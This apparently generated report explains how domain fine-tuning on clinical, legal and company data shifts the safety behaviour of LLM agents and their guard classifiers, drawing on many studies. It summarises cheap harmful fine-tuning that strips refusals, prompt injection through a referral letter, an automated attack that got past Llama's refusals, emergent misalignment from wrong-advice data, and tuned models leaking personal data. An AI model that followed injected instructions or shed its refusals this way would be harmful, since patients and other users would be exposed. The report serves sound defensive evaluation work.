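# Safety effects of domain fine-tuning on LLM agents and their guard classifiers

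## How agents, guards and fine-tuning work

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, describes fine-tuning as training a model further on "a smaller, tailored dataset". In domain fine-tuning, that data comes from one field or organisation, such as clinical notes, contracts or support chats. Hospitals, law firms and banks use it to adapt a model to their vocabulary and way of answering.

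The starting model, meaning the model before fine-tuning, has usually had safety training, in which its developer taught it to decline requests for things like weapons and malware. Fine-tuning can change that behaviour even when the data is benign, meaning that it contains no harmful requests or answers. Safety drift is any change in measured safety behaviour between the starting model and the tuned model, for better or worse. Drift matters more when the model is an agent, which takes actions through tools such as a browser or an ordering system. Many organisations also put a guard around the agent, a separate classifier that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. They often fine-tune the guard as well, so both the agent and the guard can drift.

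### How safety training produces refusals

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. It is first trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever it receives. Some of the training text is unsafe, so after this stage the model may answer a dangerous question as readily as any other.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts, write the answers they want, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. If the examples include harmful prompts answered with refusals, the model learns to refuse such prompts.

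A model can learn to refuse harmful requests from relatively few examples. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on a mixture of 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused more than 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of prompts that only sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. A false alarm is a harmless request that a model refuses or a guard blocks.

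Both results have the same cause. Training a model to give answer *y* to prompt *x* also makes *y* more likely for another prompt *x′*, roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts, which Lu and colleagues measure by how far a weight update made for one prompt also changes the output for the other. Harmful prompts are similar by this measure, so training on a thousand refusals also makes the model more likely to refuse harmful prompts it never saw. The python question resembles them too. Early in training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a plain question about hurricanes. Fine-tuning can change what a model refuses because refusal is a learned tendency without a sharp boundary, rather than a fixed list of forbidden topics.

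Much of that tendency depends on the first few words of the response. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that every refusal by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Once the model has written those words, it is very likely to complete the refusal. Likewise, if it opens by starting the task, it is very likely to continue with it.

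Commercial developers usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to favour those that score higher. *RISA* (2026) gives a short history of these scores. In the early method, people compared pairs of answers and a second model learned to predict their preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined this with supervised examples. Direct preference optimisation later dropped the second model and trained on the preference pairs, and other methods use human-written principles.

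*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, when it built GPT-5, stopped training for a plain choice between complying and refusing. The older model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance when it was worded neutrally, but refused when the same information was requested more bluntly. The newer training gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and uses their product, *h* × *s*, as the reward. A seriously unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, while a careful partial answer can still get a substantial one. Because a model trained this way may handle a risky request well without refusing it, counting only refusals can make the model look less safe than it is.

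### What fine-tuning does to the weights

An organisation that tunes a model on its own data uses the same machinery as the developer's supervised stage. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as follows, with slightly different symbols:

$$\max_{\Delta\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi}\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here Φ₀ is the starting model's weights and ΔΦ is the change that training makes to them. Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with a desired answer *y*, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th token of that answer. In a hospital, *x* might be a set of clinical notes and *y* the discharge letter a doctor wrote from them. The goal of training is to find the ΔΦ that makes all the desired answers, token by token, as probable as possible.

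The training loss is summed only over the hospital's examples. It doesn't measure whether the model still refuses to help forge a prescription, unless the data includes such requests.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, which is expensive for a model with billions of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual cheaper way. It leaves each original weight matrix *W₀* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input *x* to that layer gives

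$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If *W₀* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. The 8 is the rank, and a higher rank lets the addition represent a wider range of changes to *W₀*. *B* starts as all zeros, so before the first training step the model behaves exactly like the starting model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

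Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that, with the right settings, LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but falls behind when the data exceeds what the added matrices can store. One server can also hold many sets of these matrices, called adapters, for a single shared model, so a hospital could run a different adapter for each department.

LoRA fine-tuning can change a model's safety behavior even though the original weights *W₀* stay frozen, because every input also passes through *BA* and the sum of the two outputs determines the answer, including any refusal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* confirms that LoRA makes a model forget less of its earlier training than full fine-tuning does. It also finds that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, and that the forgetting it does cause is mostly in those directions. That result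 concerns how well the model still predicts general text, which is a different matter from whether it refuses requests. Because *W₀* is unchanged, subtracting *BA* restores the starting model for a before-and-after comparison.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent takes actions in a loop. In the loop described in *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the user's request and the history so far, reasons, and proposes an action, typically a call to a tool with certain arguments. Software executes the call and adds the result to the history. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop continues until the task is complete.

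When a clinician types a request, a hypothetical hospital assistant opens the patient's notes, drafts a message to the patient, and files orders for tests or drugs in the hospital's ordering system. The hospital built this agent by using LoRA to fine-tune a safety-trained model on its own notes, past messages and past orders. Real products are fairly similar. In *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, a 2026 NEJM AI podcast episode, the head of a company whose voice agents talk to patients describes delaying a launch while his team tested safety, and building several safeguards into each conversation.

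A clinician may catch a chatbot's bad answer about a drug dose, but an agent can file the order itself. There are also more ways for an agent to go wrong. Mou and colleagues distinguish two causes of unsafe tool calls: a user who asks for something harmful, and a prompt injection, in which third-party text, such as an instruction hidden in a referral letter, diverts the agent from a legitimate task. Either can lead the agent to use a harmful tool, or to use an ordinary tool with dangerous arguments. Dangerous arguments are probably the main concern for a hospital, because the ordering tool is legitimate and the danger is entirely in the dose.

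Mou and colleagues note that a model may refuse harmful questions in chat but still comply when asked to carry out a task that does the same harm.

### What a guard reads and what it returns

Most guards follow the pattern of Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights to classify conversations, using 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The guard's input has four parts: a list of harm categories with a description of what each forbids, an instruction to judge either the user's side or the model's side, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The guard outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", followed in the unsafe case by the codes of the violated categories. The probability of that first word also serves as a score, so a team can set the threshold for blocking.

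Judging requests and responses separately makes sense because a safe request can get an unsafe response. In one example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

A guard needs more context to judge a tool call, because the call that files an order looks much the same whether the dose is right or ten times too high. The guard that Mou and colleagues built reads the request, the history and the proposed call together before the call runs, and labels the call safe, controversial or unsafe. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can also review a finished run, name the type of risk and identify the unsafe step. It distinguishes the presence of a risk from unsafe behaviour, so an agent that encounters a hidden instruction and ignores it has behaved safely. Most guards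 still choose between two verdicts. *Safety Sentry* (2026) uses three, which are execute, ask and refuse. This suits a hospital, where it is often better to ask the doctor about an odd order before rejecting it.

The hospital assistant has two guards. The input guard checks all clinicians' requests and any notes the agent opens before they reach the agent. The output guard checks all draft messages and proposed orders before they reach a patient or the ordering system.

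An off-the-shelf guard is likely to do badly here. Clinicians routinely write about overdoses, opioids, stab wounds and suicidal thoughts, and a guard trained on public chat may block much of this. It may also allow an order for the wrong patient, because none of its categories covers that error. Inan and colleagues designed Llama Guard to be adapted in two ways. A team can rewrite the category list in the prompt, perhaps with two to four examples for each category, which leaves the weights unchanged. Or it can fine-tune the guard on its own labelled data. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, treat fine-tuning the guard as the natural choice alongside a tuned medical, legal or company agent. But the guard is itself a language model that learned the line between safe and unsafe from examples, so further training can move that line, just as it can change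 what the agent refuses.

### Counting refusals, attacks and false alarms

Suppose the hospital writes 1,000 test requests, 100 harmful and 900 harmless (the counts are invented). It sends them all to the input guard alone, then to the agent with both guards switched off.

| Requests | Number | Guard blocks | Guard passes | Agent refuses | Agent carries out | Agent does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
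| Harmful | 100 | 80 | 20 | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| Harmless | 900 | 45 | 855 | 27 | 840 | 33 |

The agent's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that it declines, is 70%. Its attack success rate, the share that it carries out or answers, is 18%. The two need not add up to 100%, because an agent can also try and fail, or produce nonsense. Before any tuning, for example, the Llama model that Hahm and colleagues tested refused 31.8% of harmful web tasks and completed 23.8%, so it neither refused nor completed the other 44%. An agent that gets better at its work may therefore complete more harmful requests even if it refuses as many as before.

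Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard catches. It caught 80 out of 100, so its recall is 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. It raised 125 alarms and 80 were correct, so its precision is 64%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 71 on a scale from 0 to 100. The guard's false alarm rate is 45 out of 900 harmless requests, or 5%, and the agent's is 27 out of 900, or 3%.

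Recall depends on the test set as well as the guard. Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of unsafe steps in one of Mou and colleagues' collections and 15% in another. Precision depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. A tenth of the requests in the invented test are harmful, but in a real hospital the share might be one in a thousand. With the same recall and false alarm rate, 100,000 requests would then produce about 5,075 alarms, of which 80 would be correct. Precision would fall from 64% to under 2%, and staff would stop reading the alarms.

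A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. If a guard catches 80 of 100 harmful test cases, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so catching 75 after tuning doesn't clearly show that the guard has become worse.

### How researchers found the problem

Until 2023, work on safety training mostly assumed that users could only send prompts to a finished model. That year, Meta released its Llama 2 models with a guide that recommended fine-tuning, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. That October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* whether safety training survives fine-tuning.

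Deliberately fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of harmful instructions it fully obeyed from 1.8% to 88.8%. The team also tested fine-tuning without any sabotage. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 against the written policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5, meaning that the model did what the instruction asked.

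| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

For Llama on Alpaca, that is a rise from 1 to 53 fully harmful responses out of 330. The comparison is careful in that each pair of tests used the same system prompt and Llama's training followed Meta's recommended settings. The prompt differed between pairs, which is why the same model has two starting values. A crude count of responses without stock refusal phrases also rose, from 11.2% to 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, so the evidence of a decline in safety doesn't rest only on GPT-4, the sole judge of harmfulness.

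Larger learning rates (bigger steps at each update) and smaller batches generally damaged safety more. More epochs (passes through the data) did not. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate was 31.8% after one epoch and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that the overtrained model had become worse at answering all questions, including harmful ones, so the lower rate need not mean that the model had become more cautious. The safety losses also varied by type of harm, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories.

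However, Alpaca and Dolly are general datasets full of examples of following instructions. Clinical notes and contracts are different, so these figures don't establish how fine-tuning on them affects a model. Later, Hahm and colleagues found the same effect in agents tuned to browse the web and write code, and Hossain and colleagues found it in three guard classifiers.

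## Deciding whether to fine-tune: measured effects of clinical, legal and company data

Hospitals, law firms and banks can adapt a language model without changing its weights, by writing better instructions or supplying the right documents with each request. So before asking how to fine-tune safely, an organisation has to decide whether the gain from fine-tuning is worth a change in safety behaviour that it can't predict. There is less evidence on clinical, legal and company data than on general instruction sets such as Alpaca, and the results vary more.

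### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

With prompting, the hospital puts its instructions, and perhaps a few sample letters, in the text the model reads before each request. With retrieval, software searches the hospital's documents for relevant passages and adds them to that text, so the model reads a question about a dose alongside the current page of the hospital's drug list. With fine-tuning, the hospital trains the model on the sample letters, and the model then writes similar letters without needing samples in the prompt.

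Retrieval suits facts that change. If a dosing rule changes, staff replace one page and the next answer can draw on it. A tuned model would need new data and another training run, and might still mix up the old and new rules. Retrieval software can also leave out records that a user has no right to see, whereas a tuned model could reveal anything it has memorised to any user. Fine-tuning makes more sense for behaviour that is hard to spell out, like coding diagnoses to a local scheme, or for getting a small, cheap model to do one narrow job thousands of times a day.

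Prompting and retrieval also have safety problems. Retrieved documents can contain prompt injections, and changing a prompt can change what a model refuses. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) added a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of 17 models that obeyed most harmful instructions in a simulated hospital room. Unethical responses fell only from 90.1% to 84.6% on average, but MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. Still, a hospital can read exactly what it changed in a prompt, which it can't do with a weight update, and it can delete a bad sentence within a minute.

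Tuning isn't guaranteed to help either. In *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a clinical assistant tuned on patient–doctor consultations did no better on medical exam questions than before, and it refused fewer harmful requests. The paper's credit-risk assistant did improve after training on 1,035 loan decisions, and its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524. Before training anything, a team can test the starting model with a good prompt and the right documents to see how much tuning could add.

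### Tests of released medical and legal models

Many organisations download a medical or legal model that somebody else has fine-tuned. An auditor can test that model against the one it was tuned from.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit. It covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and open models that the researchers tuned under controlled conditions. Benign fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and the same model often improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. Developers typically assess safety only on the starting model, and these results undermine the assumption that the findings still hold after tuning.

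Safety benchmarks can give very different results for the same model. In one case from Seth and colleagues, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on medical data refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, both standard sets of harmful requests. A supplier could truthfully publish either figure alone, and a buyer would draw opposite conclusions depending on which one they saw.

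Nakao and Takemoto tested actions instead of text, which is closer to what a hospital agent does. Their 270 harmful instructions, in nine categories, are commands to a robot in a simulated patient room, such as to ignore the emergency alarm or to give patient A the medication labelled for patient B. The model receives a description of the room and 11 robot skills, and it either picks a skill to execute or refuses. GPT-5.4 judged every response against the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke at least one principle. GPT-5.4 was the only judge, but the researchers checked 45 responses by hand and found its verdicts consistent with their own.

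The study covered 72 models, and 14 of them were medical models that the authors could pair with a general-purpose counterpart. On average the medical model's violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower. Seven of the 14 pairs improved, and a statistical test on the paired differences gave p = 0.451, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The individual families differed more clearly:

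| Medical models | General-purpose counterpart | Violation rate after medical tuning |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Lower |
| Meditron3 | Llama 3.1 | Higher |
| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | Higher |
| Aloe | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Higher |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 | Higher |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 | Lower |

The study's conclusion is that medical tuning brings no reliable safety benefit. The results show no reliable loss either, although 14 pairs are too few to rule out a modest average effect in either direction. The average is of little use to a hospital choosing between Meditron3 and UltraMedical.

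The choice of starting model seems to matter more. Proprietary models had a median violation rate of 23.7%, against 72.8% for models with openly available weights. Among the open models, larger and newer ones did better. In a regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a violation rate 10.5 points lower, and a release date one standard deviation later with a rate 13.0 points lower. These are correlations, but both are at least about three times the average difference between the medical models and their counterparts. All 17 Llama-family models in the study had violation rates above 60%, so many of the medical models were built on models that already refused few requests in this setting, which left few refusals for fine-tuning to remove. But hospitals often can't send patient data to an outside company, so the open models are the easiest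 for them to use.

Models were also worse at refusing plausible commands, such as changing a device's settings, than at refusing commands to commit theft or destroy equipment. An agent that files orders will mostly receive plausible commands.

Older evidence often fails to isolate the effect of tuning. *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,800 harmful medical requests based on nine ethical principles. GPT-4 wrote half, and Llama-2-7b-chat wrote the rest after an automated attack got past its refusals. One request asks how a doctor could manipulate a patient into agreeing to unnecessary surgery. The team tested models on 900 of the requests, and GPT-3.5 scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Six medical models averaged between 1.90 and 2.98 on GPT-4's requests, which use more medical jargon, and between 1.36 and 2.11 on Llama's. They complied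 more readily than general models with safety training.

As far as the team knew, the medical models were built from models that had never had safety training, so they had no trained refusals to lose. That makes the comparison weak evidence that medical tuning damages safety. The benchmark is better evidence that a general test can't replace a medical one, and that medical tuning doesn't make a model safe by itself. When the team trained three medical models on the other 900 requests, each paired with a polite refusal, the models became less compliant and kept their scores on medical knowledge tests. Training on general safety examples also helped with medical requests, and training on both kinds helped most.

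Ratios need the same caution, because even a small increase gives a large ratio when the starting model almost never produces harmful responses. Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* reports that fine-tuned variants were over 22 times more likely to produce a harmful response. It started with Llama-2-7B and three variants that Microsoft published for biomedicine, finance and law. The increase that Qi and colleagues found for Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca can be reported as 53-fold or as 16 percentage points.

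An audit has the advantage of testing the models people actually download. But it can seldom explain the results, because models such as UltraMedical and Meditron3 differ in data, training method and settings all at once, and their suppliers may not have published those details. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a search of the model-sharing site Hugging Face that found about 2,700 fine-tunes of four small models. Keyword filtering left about 1,300, and a language model checked whether each one's documentation stated the task, the training method, the dataset and anything about safety. The team then picked 14 models by hand from the best-documented candidates. These may not represent models with poorer documentation, and organisations that reuse fine-tunes often have to decide without full details of how they were trained.

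### Controlled runs on medical, legal and financial data

To isolate the effect of the data, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four safety-trained models on up to five kinds of benign data, with one pass of LoRA and the same settings throughout. They averaged the refusal rate over seven benchmarks, some with plain harmful requests and some with adversarial ones. The table gives the change in percentage points.

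| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 tuned models refused less often than before tuning. After legal tuning, the smaller Llama refused only about 42% of harmful requests. The field of the tuning data is a poor predictor of how much refusal rates fall. Tuning on code lowered one model's rate by 64.5 points and another's by 0.3, and the two Llama models ranked in opposite order on medical and legal data. Medical and legal results exist only for those two models, which are closely related. Each result also comes from a single run, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025),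 in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A gap of a few points between two results therefore means little, but the overall decline in refusals is hard to dismiss.

The same team's credit-risk assistant is the clearest example of a general safety test missing a company's actual problem. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop that a release committee might accept. On prompts that pushed it towards unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and responses that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to zero, while biased justifications rose from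 16 to 23, a change that is harder to attribute to chance. The model already did badly on these prompts before fine-tuning, so a bank could have found the problem by testing it on fair lending before paying for any training.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found much smaller losses. He trained three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data, and repeated every configuration with three random seeds. With four training strategies and both clean and deliberately confusing data, this came to 216 runs. The healthcare data consisted of 9,502 medical exam and research questions. The legal data combined court-case questions with questions about contract clauses, and the financial data combined instructions with short texts to classify by sentiment. The test was 200 direct requests from HarmBench, and any response without a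 stock refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. With ordinary LoRA-type tuning on clean data, the average attack success rates were:

| Starting model | Before | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

After fine-tuning on healthcare data, Gemma did not refuse about 24 of 200 requests, up from 3. Fine-tuning on legal data made almost no difference. TinyLlama refused no requests before fine-tuning, so its row can't show whether fine-tuning reduced refusals. Across all the baseline runs, scores for the same configuration differed by up to 8 points between seeds, which is more than most of the changes in the table.

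Tuning affected truthfulness separately from refusals, so a team that measured only refusals would have missed Gemma's drop in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests models with questions that tempt them into popular falsehoods, Gemma's score fell from 0.531 to 0.462 after healthcare tuning and to 0.475 after financial tuning. Llama's score rose by about 0.02 after legal and financial tuning, even though it refused slightly less.

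The study's three remedies also failed to lower attack success in the two safety-trained models. Adding general examples of preferred chatbot answers to the training data raised the rate by 9.6 points on average. Most of those examples are helpful answers, and few are refusals. An adapter trained only on such examples raised Gemma's rate from 1.5% to 24.5%, so a dataset with "harmless" in its name doesn't necessarily teach refusal.

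An earlier version of the paper reported that legal tuning had raised Llama's attack success rate to 70%. The scoring program searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that the tuned model wrote with a curly one. The corrected figure is 10.2%.

Seth and colleagues found losses of 16 to 36 points on medical and legal data, while Paramkusham found rises of 1 to 10. The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. Paramkusham used direct requests from HarmBench, and Seth and colleagues' medical Llama also looked fairly safe on HarmBench but failed badly on AdvBench. The training answers may matter too. Much of Paramkusham's healthcare data asks for a multiple-choice option or a yes, no or maybe, which may do less to change how a model opens a full reply than pages of conversation would. No experiment has tested that explanation directly, but the possibility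 makes results from training on exam questions weak reassurance for a law firm planning to train on long client letters.

### Personal data in company records

Company records also differ from public datasets because they contain names, phone numbers and booking references. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Choudhari and Singh tested whether training on these details affects safety. They trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking-support service. One version of the data had the personal details removed, one kept them, and one kept them but swapped the speakers' roles.

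The test requests came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The average rate of strong refusals across models fell from 42.6% to single digits after tuning. It fell most in models tuned on data containing personal details, which also leaked such details while giving a harmful response in a double-digit percentage of cases. The tuned models often drifted back to bookings when asked philosophical questions, and those trained on personal data sometimes produced identifiers in the middle of these irrelevant answers. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but didn't reliably restore the refusals.

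Choudhari and Singh call the removal of personal data a first-order safety measure. That seems right for leaks, since a model can't repeat a phone number that wasn't in its training data. For refusals it is at best a partial measure, because domain tuning moved the models from refusal towards compliance with or without personal data. This is probably because booking agents almost never refuse anything, so 5,000 examples of quick, obliging replies train the models to comply. Even before tuning, the models refused fewer than half of these requests.

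Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that fine-tuned models can expose personal data that appears only in the training inputs, not in the answers they learn to write. A hospital that trains a model to write discharge letters from notes would therefore need to remove personal data from the notes as well as the letters.

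A tuned model can also mishandle information it receives during use. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, studied contextual privacy, the ability to judge whether information suits the person and the occasion. An assistant with poor contextual privacy might put a patient's psychiatric history in a message to the transport desk. The team tested six open and closed models with five fine-tuning datasets. Tuned models shared information inappropriately with tools and carried it from one context into another where it didn't belong. Several ordinary features of training data could cause this, including emotional conversations, details about users, code that prints its internal variables, and a strong emphasis on helpfulness.

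The models kept good scores on standard safety and capability benchmarks throughout. Refusal tests are therefore less likely to reveal the problem here than in the booking study, where refusals also collapsed. An agent with access to patient records could pass every refusal test and still disclose private information to someone who should not have it.

### Wrong advice in the training data

The training data discussed so far contained broadly sound answers. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer has a separate effect, called emergent misalignment, in which the model begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw this in a model they had trained to write insecure code.

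*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the finding to professional advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. In every field, fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers caused significant misalignment on a set of general questions, more than the insecure code had caused. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtle errors, which a reviewer in a hurry would miss, contained more technical detail and caused slightly more misalignment.

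The training topic doesn't have to be dangerous in itself. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports the effect in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, after training on wrong advice about careers, education or cars. Before this training, more than 95% of the model's answers to 44 test questions counted as aligned. After training on bad career advice, it gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, but also to questions about its worldview and everyday personal matters.

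The answers in such data are harmful, so it isn't benign in the sense used here. These results therefore don't prove that accurate clinical letters make a model malicious. The practical risk is that a hospital believes its data is benign when some of the advice in it is outdated or wrong.

The experiments provide little evidence about how much wrong advice is harmful at the levels a hospital's data might contain. The wrong-answer sets in *Persona Features* were wrong by design, while a hospital archive might have only an occasional error. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used more diluted data, training Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Only one of the six resulting models, Qwen with the financial advice, showed significant misalignment, in 18% of answers (±8 points). The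 other five showed almost none. The paper attributes the low rates to the ordinary chat, but this explanation rests on a comparison with earlier work and on only ten test questions.

Paramkusham inserted misleading statements into about 60% of the training examples and found no consistent effect on refusals or truthfulness. In nearly all of those examples, the misleading statement was in the question and the model still trained on the right answer. In the experiments that produced misalignment, the answers themselves were wrong. This also suggests that clinicians at a hospital should check the letters and recommendations the model will imitate before they check the messy notes used as inputs.

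### Small open models and large hosted ones

Nearly all the controlled runs above used models with 1 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than those the leading companies sell access to. One reason is that small models cost less to train. Paramkusham, for example, could train his on a single consumer graphics card. Another reason is access to weights. According to CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a review by a policy centre at Georgetown University, researchers did almost nothing with closed models except send prompts, and most studies that fine-tuned a model needed its weights.

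A few teams have still fine-tuned closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, *Persona Features* found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and Goel and colleagues found privacy failures in both closed and open models. So being large or hosted by its developer doesn't protect a model from these failures.

The three studies disagree about which safeguards fine-tuning weakens. Qi and colleagues found that refusals weakened, whereas Goel and colleagues found that standard safety scores held up but privacy failed. The studies used different models and data in different years, and safety training may have improved between them. None of the three tested how fine-tuning on accurate clinical letters or contracts affects refusals in a current hosted model, which is what a hospital or law firm considering this would most like to know. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o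 are also several generations old.

Results on small models could overstate the danger for large ones. MedGemma's safety got worse at 4 billion weights and better at 27 billion, which fits that idea, but this is only one family at two sizes. The largest models in Nakao and Takemoto's study were also safer before any tuning, so tuning could reduce their safety by more. The published evidence applies fairly directly to organisations that tune a small open model on their own servers. It gives those tuning a large hosted model a reason to test, but does little to predict the result.

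### Questions to answer before tuning

1. What does the starting model still get wrong when it has a good prompt and the right documents? If the errors are missing facts, retrieval is the better first attempt. If they are errors of format or manner that persist after several rewrites of the prompt, there is a case for tuning.

2. Which harms matter in this job, and does a test for them exist? A bank needs fair-lending prompts, and a hospital needs wrong-patient orders and misdirected records. Each harmful test should have a harmless twin, or a model that refuses everything will look excellent.

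3. How does the starting model do on that test, in the format it will use at work? Nakao and Takemoto's results suggest that many open models would fail before any tuning. It is cheaper to change the starting model at this stage than after training.

4. Who has checked the training answers? Somebody with the right expertise should look for outdated or wrong advice, and somebody should remove personal details from both the inputs and the answers. It is also worth counting how many of the answers decline a request. In customer-service records the count may be close to zero.

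5. How small a change does the team need to detect? In the two safety-trained models in Paramkusham's table, attack success rose from 5.0% to 8.8% on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, a team would need to send about 700 harmful requests to each version of the model (treating the two sets of answers as independent samples). A test of 50 requests would probably miss it.

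6. If the model comes ready-tuned, can the supplier name the exact starting model, the data and the training method? Without the starting model there is no before-and-after comparison, and without the recipe nobody can say whether the next release will behave the same way.

7. What result would stop the release, and who will repeat the tests after the next round of training? It is best to write the limits down before anyone has seen the tuned model's scores, because a 4-point loss of refusals is much easier to excuse once the model is good at its job.

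## Training a model to act: effects on agents that use tools

The experiments on clinical, legal and company data mostly trained models to write answers. The hospital assistant also has to look up results and file orders, and models usually learn to do this from demonstrations. This training can make the agent better at all kinds of tasks, including harmful ones, and may also make it less willing to refuse.

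### What demonstrations contain

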